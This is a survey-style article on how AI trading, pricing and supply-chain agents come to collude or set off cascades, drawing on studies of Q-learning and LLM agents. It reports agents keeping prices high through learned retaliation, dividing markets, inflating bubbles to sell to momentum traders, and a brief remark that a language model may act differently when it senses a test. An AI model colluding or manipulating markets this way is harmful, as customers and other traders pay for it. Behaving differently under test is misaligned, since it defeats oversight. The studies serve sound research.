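# How coordination rules among AI agents cause collusion and cascades in trading and supply chains

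## Agents, coordination rules and the two kinds of harm

Programs that set prices, trade securities and order inventory can damage a market even when each one follows its rule correctly. Sellers' programs may all learn not to undercut one another, so customers pay more than they would if the sellers competed. Traders' programs may all sell because the others have sold, so the price falls much further than the news that prompted the first sale would justify.

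An agent is anyone or anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. People and firms are agents, and so is a pricing program that raises or lowers a price to earn more. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides an LLM trading agent into four parts. Perception takes in prices, news and charts, memory keeps earlier observations and trades, reasoning uses both to make a decision, and execution sends the order to the market. The outcome then feeds into the agent's next decision. Each agent's orders also move the price that the other agents perceive, and so affect their decisions too.

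An agent swarm is a large number of agents working in one system, often running on the same few models. It may have a central controller, but many separately owned trading agents in a market are also a swarm. A coordination rule is any rule, protocol or learned habit through which one agent's action influences what the others do, even if nobody intended it to coordinate them.

The subject is part of the wider study of multi-agent risks. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures among AI agents into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where people want them to compete). The paper covers cascades under two of its seven risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, rather than as a separate type of failure.

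### Prices, order books and supply chains

Suppose two shops sell the same bottle of wine, which costs each of them $2, and customers buy 120 − 10p bottles a day at a price of p dollars. If the shops compete, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to about $2, the competitive price. The cartel price, which maximizes the shops' combined profit of (p − 2)(120 − 10p), is $7. At that price, customers buy 50 bottles a day instead of 100, and the shops share a daily profit of $250 instead of almost nothing.

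The cartel price is fragile because a shop that drops its price to $6.90 while the other stays at $7 takes every customer and raises its daily profit from $125 to about $250. Whether a shop undercuts its rival depends on what it expects the rival to do the next day, and most research on collusion is about that expectation.

Real products differ a little, so a small price cut wins only some of a rival's customers, and the competitive price is above cost. Economists therefore use a more general competitive benchmark, the set of prices at which no seller could increase its immediate profit by changing only its own price. Game theorists call this the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

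Prices on a stock exchange come from its order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, ranked by price. Suppose there are offers to buy 400 shares at $10.00, 600 at $9.99 and 1,000 at $9.95. A trader who sells 1,500 shares at once uses up the first two offers and half of the third, so the best price left for the next seller is $9.95. Price impact is how far the price moves for each unit of net buying or selling, in this case 5 cents for 1,500 shares. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. With half as many shares on offer at each price, the same order would use up all three offers and leave 500 shares to sell at lower prices.

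Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. Many are free to cancel their offers when prices move fast, so liquidity can vanish when sellers need it most. Market makers may also collude by all keeping the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. Well-informed traders may collude by each trading less than their immediate profit would justify, so that prices reflect less of what they know.

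Firms in a supply chain affect one another mainly through quantities. The standard teaching model is the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) reran it with LLM agents as the players in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. The chain has four stages: retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player decides only how much to order from the stage above. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players may not talk to one another, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill. Many order too much because they fail to count the beer they have ordered but not yet received. A small change in what customers buy can then become a large swing in orders at the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

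### Four kinds of coordination rule

Some coordination rules belong to the venue and bind everyone who trades there. An auction format determines what bidders learn about one another's bids, an order book determines whose offer trades first, and a margin rule determines when a trader who borrowed money to buy must sell. For example, a trader might buy $100 of stock, half of it with a loan, through a broker who requires the trader's own stake to stay above 30% of the stock's value. If the stock's value falls below about $71, the broker sells it, whatever the trader or the trader's agent thinks of its prospects. The sale also lowers the price for every other borrower who holds the stock.

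Agents can also coordinate through direct messages. Two pricing agents with a chat channel can propose prices to each other and complain when one departs from the agreed price. A retailer and a wholesaler can use the same sort of channel to share sales figures, which benefits everyone. Economists usually call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will work for AI agents, whose ways of communicating may look nothing like human conversation.

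Agents that never communicate may still act alike because they share software or data. In a September 2026 demonstration of trading agents from Robinhood, a US retail brokerage, the user chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A few models may therefore serve a very large number of customers. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, write that people who build their own agents also copy a handful of published designs and use the same models and news feeds, so one shock reaches many agents at once. An observer who sees only the trades may find it hard to tell this shared reaction from a conspiracy.

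A habit that agents learn from experience can also work as a rule, even though nobody wrote it. If a rival matches a pricing program's price cuts every time, the program may eventually stop cutting, even if its developers didn't intend this. Hammond and colleagues write that AI systems may collude simply because they learn that it is profitable.

The source of a rule affects how it can be changed. An exchange can rewrite its margin requirements, but a learned habit has no author who could be asked to revise it, and it may exist only as a table of numbers inside each seller's software.

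### Collusion and cascades

In collusion, agents compete less than they should. Sellers gain and their customers lose a little on every purchase for as long as the collusion lasts. No single day stands out, and overpricing is hard to detect without a competitive benchmark. Tacit collusion, which involves no agreement or messages, is also hard to address through the law. Hammond and colleagues note that it is difficult to ascribe an intention to collude to a simple trading algorithm, and that existing legislation may not cover what such algorithms do.

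A cascade is a chain in which each reaction to a shock triggers further reactions, so that the total effect exceeds the first shock. If every fall in price triggers sales that cause a further fall half as large, a first fall of 1% becomes 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, or 2% in all. Hardly anyone gains by design. Those who sell near the bottom lose, and whoever happens to have cash then buys cheaply. The harm is sudden and can run its course in minutes on an exchange, though it takes much longer in a supply chain with two-week deliveries. Wang and Saxena produced a cascade without an attacker in a simulated stock market, where 400 agents that sell when prices fall turned a crash of 9.2%, about the size of the one in 2010, into a crash of 17.3%.

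Collusion depends on agents resisting the temptation to cut prices, whereas a cascade depends on agents yielding to pressure immediately, but the same rule can contribute to both. If every agent sees every price immediately, a seller knows that rivals will respond to a price cut before it has earned much, and all potential sellers of a share see its price fall at the same time.

Errors by a single agent are a separate problem from collusion and cascades. In Long and colleagues' Beer Game trials, some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. A developer can find such faults by testing the agent alone, but collusion and cascades can appear among agents that have each passed such a test.

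An outside attack differs because someone wants to cause the damage or profit from it. In 2000 a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena gave that release to three current LLMs, and all three sold their whole position. The categories overlap, since a hoax or a blunder can start a cascade. The spread of the cascade then depends on the coordination rules.

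### Where agents trade and order stock now

Retail investors have adopted trading agents quickly, though so far with little money. In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform. By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account, according to Robinhood (2026). The number of trades is probably far smaller, because the tools also supply market data, although Roberts reported the 30 million uses as transactions.

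Robinhood has since built agents into its app, which has about 29 million customers. An agent can spend only what the customer has put in a dedicated account, and the customer approves each trade unless they switch that setting off. Approval may not do much to limit trading in the same direction if thousands of customers are approving the same suggestion. In October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held over $250 million, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, or roughly $1,700 an account if the number of accounts had not grown much since September. Sums of that size are unlikely to move the price of a large company's shares, but they could move the price of a thinly traded stock. Customers of eToro, Public and Coinbase can connect their own agents too.

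St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, because agents may go rogue and because relationships between people still matter in trading. Large investors do use AI under human supervision. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, interviewed Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of the asset manager Acadian, about using it to execute trades. The crypto industry expects a faster change. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics firm Nansen, predicted that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028, as Ang (2026) reported in *Who's trading your crypto?*. Both Svanevik's firm and the human traders have a stake in the answer, so their forecasts are weak evidence.

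Procurement and inventory are further behind. Long and colleagues describe most uses of LLMs in supply chains as narrow, such as a single model that forecasts demand or decides when to replenish a product. A chain in which separate LLM agents run each firm's ordering and react to one another is still a goal, and their evidence on how such a chain would behave comes from simulation.

The best-known cases of market trouble caused by machines predate today's AI agents and involved fixed algorithms, which follow written instructions and do not learn. In the crash of October 1987, funds followed a formula known as portfolio insurance, which required them to sell more stock index futures as prices fell. Fixed algorithms also traded in the Flash Crash of 2010. In 2012, a fault in its own software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, but this was a single-agent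 error, not a cascade. The pricing software that German petrol stations began adopting in 2017 is more flexible than a fixed algorithm because it adapts to rivals' prices and the weather, but it is not a language model.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference between conventional algorithms and LLM agents matters. People can inspect a conventional algorithm's written logic, and a version that has passed its checks will respond to the same inputs in the same way until the firm changes it. An LLM agent gives plain-text reasons that may misstate why it acted. It carries memories between sessions and may decide differently on identical inputs, and its vendor may update the underlying model. The crashes of 1987 and 2010 are therefore good evidence of how order books and selling rules spread a shock, whoever starts it, but they reveal little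 about how often LLM agents will start one.

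## How learning algorithms come to collude without an agreement

Two sellers can keep prices high without speaking to each other if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Economists worked out this logic for human sellers decades ago. More recent experiments show that simple learning programs can reach the same behavior by trial and error. The experiments also show that some programs charge too much just because they learn badly.

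### When a price cut doesn't pay

Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day when both charge the cartel price and $4 a day when they compete. A seller that undercuts the other earns $18 that day. If they set prices only once, both would undercut. But they set prices every day, and each follows a trigger strategy, keeping its price high until the other seller cuts and competing from that day on.

Whether this holds depends on the sellers' patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, the value today of a dollar of profit that arrives one period later. Keeping the price high is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 18 today and 4 on every later day, or 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). The high price is at least as good when

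δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

With these numbers, δ must be at least (18 − 10)/(18 − 4), or about 0.57. The numerator is the $8 a seller gains by cheating today, and the denominator adds to it the $6 the seller loses on each later day.

Impatience rarely prevents collusion. For a seller that resets its price daily and discounts the future at 10% a year, δ is about 0.9997. The number of rivals matters more. If several wine shops share the $250 cartel profit from the earlier example, a shop that undercuts the others takes nearly all of it, so the threshold is 0.5 with two shops and 0.9 with ten. Slow detection also makes collusion harder. If the other seller needs two days to notice a price cut, the seller that made the cut earns $18 twice, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.57 to 0.76.

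The condition shows when collusion can last, but not how two sellers who never talk would both come to use trigger strategies, since competing every day is just as stable. People usually need to communicate to move from competing to colluding, which is why competition authorities look for messages and meetings. A learning program might make that move without communicating.

### How a program learns by trial and error

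Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table. Each row is a state the program can observe, such as yesterday's prices, and each column is an action, such as a price it could charge today. Each cell holds a Q-value, the program's estimate of the long-run profit from taking that action in that state. The program has no built-in information about how customers behave or even that it has a rival.

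After every action, the program updates a single cell:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest Q in the next state)

For example, suppose a program's estimate for charging $7 after a day of high prices is 100. It charges $7, earns 10 and reaches a state where the highest estimate is 110. With δ at 0.95, the new value is 10 + 0.95 × 110, or 114.5. If α is 0.1, the old estimate moves a tenth of the way from 100 to 114.5 and becomes 101.45.

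The learning rate, α, determines how fast the program replaces old experience with new. At a rate of 0.1, an outcome has almost no weight left after 100 further updates of the same cell. At 0.01, it keeps 37% of its original weight. A low rate gives more accurate estimates but makes learning much slower.

The program explores, choosing an action at random, with some probability, and otherwise exploits, choosing the action with the highest estimate in its table. Without exploration, it would never test whether other actions were better. The probability of exploring starts near 100% and decays toward zero, typically as e^(−βt), where t counts periods and β sets the speed. Once exploration has faded, an estimate that is too low can stay that way forever, because the program no longer takes the action that would correct it.

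If the state includes the rival's last price, the table can hold one price for the day after the rival cuts its price and another for the day after it doesn't. A trigger strategy is therefore one of many that the algorithm can learn, even though nothing in its update rule refers to punishment.

### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that the table does fill up in roughly this way. Two Q-learning programs sold slightly different products and chose among 15 prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the cartel price. Each program remembered both prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 cells, one for each price in each state. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and ended a run when neither program's preferred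 prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

The profit-gain index is the programs' average profit minus the competitive profit, divided by the cartel profit minus the competitive profit. It is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. Sellers who would earn $4 under competition and $10 in a cartel, but earn $9, score 0.83. Across a wide range of learning rates and exploration speeds, the programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main example, the score was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, so extra competitors helped customers but didn't restore full competition.

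High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period. Both then raised their prices gradually and were back near the old level within several periods. This price war was shorter than the punishment in the textbook trigger strategy, but the program that cut its price first still lost more during it than it had gained from the cut.

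Collusion was easy in this setting because each program observed its rival's exact price and demand never changed. On an exchange, traders usually don't know who bought what, and the price moves for many reasons besides a rival's orders.

### Traders that collude by trading less

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with those features. A new short-lived asset trades in each period, much like an option on its last day. A few informed speculators know what it will be worth at the end of the period. Noise traders buy or sell at random, for example because they need cash. Information-insensitive investors, such as pension funds buying protection or amateurs reading price charts, buy more when the price is below the asset's usual value, whatever the news. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and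 noise traders but can't tell which orders came from which group. It sets a price that balances the risk of holding a large position against the risk of being wrong about the asset's value.

A speculator earns the gap between value and price on every unit it buys, but its buying narrows that gap for everyone. Speculators therefore collude by trading less. In a simple example, there are two speculators and the price moves in fixed proportion to their orders. When the asset is worth $1 more than usual, competing speculators buy until the price has risen by 67 cents. A cartel would stop at 50 cents, and each member would trade a quarter less and earn 12.5% more. With these profits, the patience condition requires a δ of at least about 0.53, and Dou and colleagues set it at 0.95.

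They replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that knew the asset's current value and remembered only the previous period's price and value. The learning rate was 0.01, and a program's exploration rate halved only after it had encountered a given asset value about 1.4 million times.

**Price triggers.** When noise trading was light and information-insensitive investors were numerous, the price revealed how much the speculators had bought. Two programs earned profits about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. This was only about 10% more than they would have earned under competition, because even a perfect cartel would have earned only slightly more.

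The programs learned to trade this way in stages. While both were exploring, large trades looked best because they were profitable against a rival that traded at random. Once both stopped exploring and traded heavily against each other, large trades became less profitable and their Q-values fell. Small trades then had the higher Q-values in states where the last price had moved only moderately toward the asset's value. When both programs made small trades, they returned to the same kind of state, which reinforced the habit. After a large price move, heavy trading still had the higher Q-value, and this heavy trading served as the punishment.

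Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected random order to the market. When the order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade, the programs did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both programs traded more heavily in the next period, by similar amounts in each case, and a little more than usual in the period after. The similar response to such different shocks suggests that the programs react once an order passes a threshold. In the most convincing test, the programs could not observe the previous price, and their extra profit fell to zero.

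With heavy noise trading, the programs can learn little from the price about what the other speculators did, so price triggers can't work. The programs still earned more than the competitive profit. Dou and colleagues trace this to over-pruning, a lopsided learning error that they call "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of price triggers.

A large trade might pay 10 on average but, because of noise, pay either 60 or −40 each time, while a small trade always pays 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring future profits, one bad result lowers the program's estimate for the large trade from 10 to 5. The program then switches to the small trade and may never go back. One good result raises the estimate to 15, but the program then repeats the large trade, and more results bring the estimate back down. The program therefore tends to correct its overestimates,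 but its underestimates tend to last because it stops making the trade. Noise affects large trades the most, so the program abandons too many of them. If all the speculators learn this way, they all trade less and all benefit.

Here, too, the researchers forced one speculator to trade more for a single period, and it earned more at its rival's expense. With light noise, both speculators then traded heavily and lost money. With heavy noise, the rival didn't react, and the speculator that had profited from trading more went back to trading less.

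Over-pruning also became dominant when there were few information-insensitive investors, no matter how little noise there was. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives, so speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and the random orders obscure theirs.

Collusion is therefore strongest when there is very little noise or a lot of it, and weakest in between. The two mechanisms also respond differently to patience. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.95 increased collusion when noise was light, as the patience condition predicts, but made almost no difference when noise was heavy. Adding speculators weakened both kinds of collusion, though with light noise the decline began only at four speculators.

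### What the other traders lose

Dou and colleagues found three kinds of damage, regardless of the mechanism. Prices became less informative because the speculators' orders were smaller relative to the random ones. Mispricing, the average gap between price and value, grew. Liquidity fell, by a measure based on how much of a random order ends up in the market maker's holdings.

By the simple algebra above, speculators who get three quarters of the way to cartel profit let the price rise by roughly 58 cents, rather than 67, when the asset's value rises by $1. The price is then off by 42 cents instead of 33, so mispricing is about a quarter worse, while the speculators' profits rise by only 10%. The mispricing affects anyone who relies on the price, including people who never trade with the speculators.

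In the simulation with light noise, each of the two speculators earned about 54 units per period, and information-insensitive investors lost the 108 units that the speculators gained. If the speculators had competed, they would have earned about 49 each, so most of that loss would have occurred anyway. With heavy noise, each speculator again earned about 54, but information-insensitive investors lost 88 and noise traders lost 20. The market maker broke even in both cases.

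In a 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues point out a paradox in the price-trigger mechanism. Speculators need informative prices to police one another, but their collusion makes prices less informative. This kind of collusion therefore works best in markets that reveal information well, and it prevents those markets from becoming perfectly efficient.

### When collusion creates a bubble

The Q-learning programs in that study react to past outcomes. In a second paper by the same three researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the programs can also plan, meaning they predict how today's trades will change the situations they face later. The paper describes a market with a few informed speculators, positive-feedback investors and arbitrageurs. Positive-feedback investors, also called momentum traders, buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.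 Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so.

Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $104. Speculators who know this could buy until the price reaches $104 and stop. If they keep buying together until it reaches $107, momentum traders may push it to $110, and the speculators can sell to them. The price then falls back to $104. The momentum traders bought near the top, so they pay for the speculators' profit. After bad news, speculators can do the reverse and push the price too low.

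This is harder to sustain than trading less. Once the bubble is large, every speculator would like to sell before the others do, so they no longer want to follow the plan that suited them all at the start. Punishment is also weak, because if one speculator drops out early, no large bubble forms and the others have little to take away from that speculator. According to Dou, the planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using what the paper calls compounded price-trigger rules. When positive-feedback trading was strong, they settled on creating bubbles and exploiting them.

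Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* compares the planners with simpler programs, the reactive Q-learners. When an asset's value rose, the planners drove its price up by more than the rise in value, then sold together until the price returned to the asset's value. The reactive Q-learners didn't do this. In the accompanying slides, Goldstein (2026) calls the joint selling a "crash-like reversal".

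The result complicates the distinction between collusion as a slow overcharge and cascades as a sudden loss. The speculators cooperate, as in any cartel, but they do so to set off a chain of reactions among other traders. The scheme depends on who those traders are. Without momentum traders, the speculators would have nobody to sell to at the top, and arbitrageurs with enough money would sell into the bubble before it grew. The scheme would work better in a market full of trading agents that follow recent price trends.

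### Market makers and gradient learners

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2026) had Q-learning market makers compete to sell an asset to investors, some of whom might know more about it than the market makers did. The competitive benchmark is the Glosten-Milgrom price, at which a market maker breaks even on average. It is above the asset's average value because the market maker has to cover its losses to better-informed buyers.

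The programs lowered their prices at first, then stopped too soon. Even after about a million simulated trades, they sometimes quoted almost twice the competitive price, according to HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026). They learned to charge more when informed buyers posed a greater risk. They raised prices quickly when conditions squeezed their profits but were slow to lower them when conditions improved.

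These market makers overpriced because they learned poorly from noisy results. A program that undercut its rival might lose money on that trade by bad luck, and after enough such trades it stopped undercutting. Price triggers can't explain the overpricing, because the programs had no memory of earlier prices and so couldn't punish anyone. Greater uncertainty about the asset's value or about demand made the overpricing worse, and a smaller tick size (the minimum step between prices) sometimes did too. Smaller steps make undercutting cheaper, which should help investors, but they also give the programs more prices to test, so each price gets fewer trials. Adding more market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level.

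Foscari and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Invisible Handshake* that learning algorithms can collude without a Q-table or random exploration. In their model, a market maker and a trader who buys from it and sells to it each use methods such as gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy slightly in the direction that increases the agent's wealth. They proved that the two can drift toward strategies that hold the price above its competitive level, even when the market is very liquid and each trade is small. Anyone who holds shares is richer on paper when their price rises, so a buyer and a seller may both gain from pushing it up. However, the model has no third trader who could profit by selling at the inflated price.

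### How much the simulations prove

The most obvious objection is that learning takes too long. Calvano and colleagues' main example needed about 850,000 periods on average, or more than 2,300 years for a shop that sets one price a day. Dou and colleagues' runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. A US stock exchange is open for about 5.9 million seconds a year, so those runs would last between 3 and 8,500 years at one decision a second, or between six hours and eight and a half years at one decision a millisecond. No real market stays the same for years, so firms' programs seem unlikely to learn price triggers from live trading except at very high speed.

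Dou and colleagues reply that funds train their programs in simulated markets before using them. This answers only half of the objection, because the programs that colluded in the experiments had learned together, each adapting to the other's habits. A fund that trains its program in private has to guess what its rivals' programs are like. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took pricing programs that had learned to collude and tested them outside their training setting. Collusion consistently broke down, and the programs went back to competitive prices. Collusion survived better when the researchers restricted the programs' strategies, which kept the programs from tailoring their behavior so closely to one rival.

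Slow learning can also hurt customers. Colliard and colleagues' market makers charged too much because they had learned too little, and they might have needed billions of trades to reach competitive prices. In a real market, programs could easily have too little time to learn either price triggers or undercutting.

A second objection is that much of what looks like collusion is an artefact of learning. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, studied programs that operate batteries, buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. The programs quickly reached outcomes that resembled collusion. They argued that imperfect exploration, rather than sophisticated strategy, could be the reason, and showed that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs were learning.

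The objection applies to some results more than others. Calvano and colleagues' programs retaliated when one of them cut its price, and Dou and colleagues' low-noise speculators lost their extra profit when they could no longer see past prices. Poor exploration alone would not produce that pattern. But over-pruning and the market makers' overpricing are artefacts in Abada and Lambin's sense, and Dou and colleagues accept that Calvano and colleagues might not call over-pruning collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, goes further and objects to calling anything collusion if it involves no agreement or intent. For price triggers, this is mostly a dispute about terms, since economists have long called this behavior tacit collusion. Brown has a stronger case on over-pruning, because no speculator is responding to what another one did.

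The distinction matters because overpricing caused by over-pruning is easier to undo than overpricing caused by price triggers. A speculator that over-prunes could earn more by trading more, and its rivals wouldn't punish it. A firm with a better learning method therefore has an incentive to use it, and the overpricing should shrink as it does. With price triggers, a firm that deviates loses money. Dou and colleagues would answer that over-pruning comes from a general tendency of trial-and-error learning to stop testing actions that have gone badly, and that better software won't easily remove it. They also warn that limiting programs' memory, an obvious way to prevent price triggers, could make over-pruning worse. Until someone fixes the learning, customers pay the higher price under either mechanism.

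A third objection is that firms use trading systems far more sophisticated than a table with three observations per period. It isn't obvious whether simple programs overstate or understate the risk of collusion. When Dou and colleagues gave their programs more history, price-trigger collusion became stronger, and planning made a new kind of manipulation possible. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table, in a market calibrated to have realistic patterns in returns. Its programs behaved much as a fully informed, rational investor would, though in some settings they performed much worse. This suggests that more modern programs can learn to allow for their own effect on prices, which is a precondition for colluding by trading less. Agents built on language models are different again, because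 their training data already includes descriptions of price wars.

Firms have begun to use reinforcement learning in real markets. Dou and colleagues cite a Nasdaq order type that uses it and has US regulators' approval, as well as trading bots from large online platforms. These examples don't show whether the algorithms collude.

Goldstein argues that the gap between laboratory and market is of little concern when the subjects are AI. People may act differently when they know that they are in an experiment, whereas a trading program doesn't know the difference, so its behavior in a simulation should be credible evidence of its behavior in a market. That is right about one source of error. A Q-learning program won't compete harder because a researcher is watching. (A language model might, since it can sometimes tell from the wording of a task that it is in a test.)

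But most doubts about these experiments concern the market rather than the program. Dou and colleagues' results change with the amount of noise, the number of speculators and the share of investors who ignore news, all of which the researchers chose. The speculators also all learned by the same method in a market with fixed rules, whereas real rivals use different software and replace it often. The same program could therefore collude in one market and compete in another. To find out which case is closer to reality, researchers would need records of which firms use which algorithms, and Goldstein acknowledges that they don't have them.

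## How language-model agents form and break cartels

A Q-learning program may need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn that price cuts bring retaliation. A firm can use an LLM agent right away because the agent's training text, which includes economics textbooks and reports of price wars, already describes this retaliation. The firm also sets the agent's goal in ordinary English, so rewording the goal can change the prices the agent sets. An agent with an email account can also propose a cartel to its rivals.

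### A change of wording that raises prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put LLM agents into the market in which Calvano and colleagues had tested Q-learning. Two sellers offer slightly different products that cost $1 each to supply. The competitive price is about $1.47 and the cartel price is $1.92. In each of 300 periods, an agent receives both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, writes notes for its next turn and chooses a price. The agents can't exchange messages, and neither knows the demand formula or that its rival is a program. The researchers used GPT-4 because it was the only one of the five models they tried that reliably found the best price when it had the market to itself.

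The researchers told every agent that its top priority was to maximize long-run profit, then added one of two endings to the instructions. In the first, P1, they asked the agent to explore different strategies but "not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, P2, they also invited risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither ending mentions collusion or retaliation.

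Over 21 runs with P2, prices in the last 50 periods averaged $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and cartel prices. P1 agents charged more, sometimes even more than the cartel price, and their combined profits were close to the most a cartel could earn. Their higher prices weren't due to ignorance of how price affects sales, because when Fish and colleagues asked fresh P1 agents whether a lower price would usually sell more, the agents said yes all 20 times.

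A firm that tests its agent only against a copy of itself would therefore choose P1. But when a P1 agent competed with a P2 agent, the P2 agent charged less and earned more, although both prices stayed above the competitive level. The very high prices under P1 may depend on both firms choosing similar instructions.

The behavior persisted with a newer model. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged $1.79, with a median of $1.72. The wording of instructions also affected bidding in auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders competed repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, with the winner paying its own bid. Each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when told that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

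### What the agents wrote about price wars

An LLM agent's notes provide evidence that a Q-table can't. The agents in the pricing experiment wrote 88,419 sentences of plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one, and P1 agents wrote more of them than P2 agents.

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose prices again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were about 4 cents higher than the originals. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about the same amount. The price-war sentences raised prices less for P1 agents (2 cents) than for P2 agents (6 cents), perhaps because P1 agents were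 already avoiding price wars without writing about them.

The experiment shows that concern about price wars pushes prices up, but 4 cents is a small part of the 22 cents by which even P2 agents exceeded the competitive price. Actual retaliation was also mild. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, a P1 agent's next price was about 1 cent lower on average, and a P2 agent's about 0.2 cents lower. Fish and colleagues see a pattern of reward and punishment in this, since the response lasted for several periods and was stronger under P1. By these estimates, though, a seller that cut its price slightly had little to fear. The agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price war that their rivals would never have started. (A large, sudden cut might have provoked more, but the researchers didn't force one, as Calvano and colleagues did.)

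### Dividing the market

Sellers can also collude by dividing up markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms run by LLM agents chose how much to produce of two goods. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity of that good on sale. In the main setting, one firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The agents saw past quantities and prices but couldn't communicate, and they didn't know that the game would end after 50 rounds.

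If the firms compete, each makes some of both goods, prices are about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the good it produces more cheaply, and only as much of it as a monopolist would, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800 a round.

In a representative run, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the goods completely between them. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its competitive level, which implies prices of about 69. Neither agent re-entered a market it had left, although doing so against a rival producing the monopoly quantity would at first have added about 200 a round to its profit.

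Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation. They may be right, but they never tested this by forcing an agent back into the other's market. An agent that reads its own earlier plan to specialize may simply keep following it. Specializing can also be innocent when each firm is better at making one of the goods, although GPT-4.1 agents still divided the market when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. Many of the six models studied divided the market, but only a few cut production enough to hurt buyers.

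### Which differences break collusion

Most of these experiments paired identical agents. Real firms choose different models, goals and data, and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which of these differences matter. They used the same two-seller market and an open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents a discount factor of 0, so myopic agents counted only the current period's profit. Each pairing had 10 runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods.

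| Sellers | Average price | Rise over $1.47 | Average periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic LLMs | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Two patient LLMs | $1.80 | +22% | 195 |
| One patient and one myopic LLM | $1.62 | +10% | 141 |
| Two LLMs, one without data on its rival's prices | $1.58 | +7% | 151 |
| LLM and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | +2% | never |
| LLM and Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | +8% | never |
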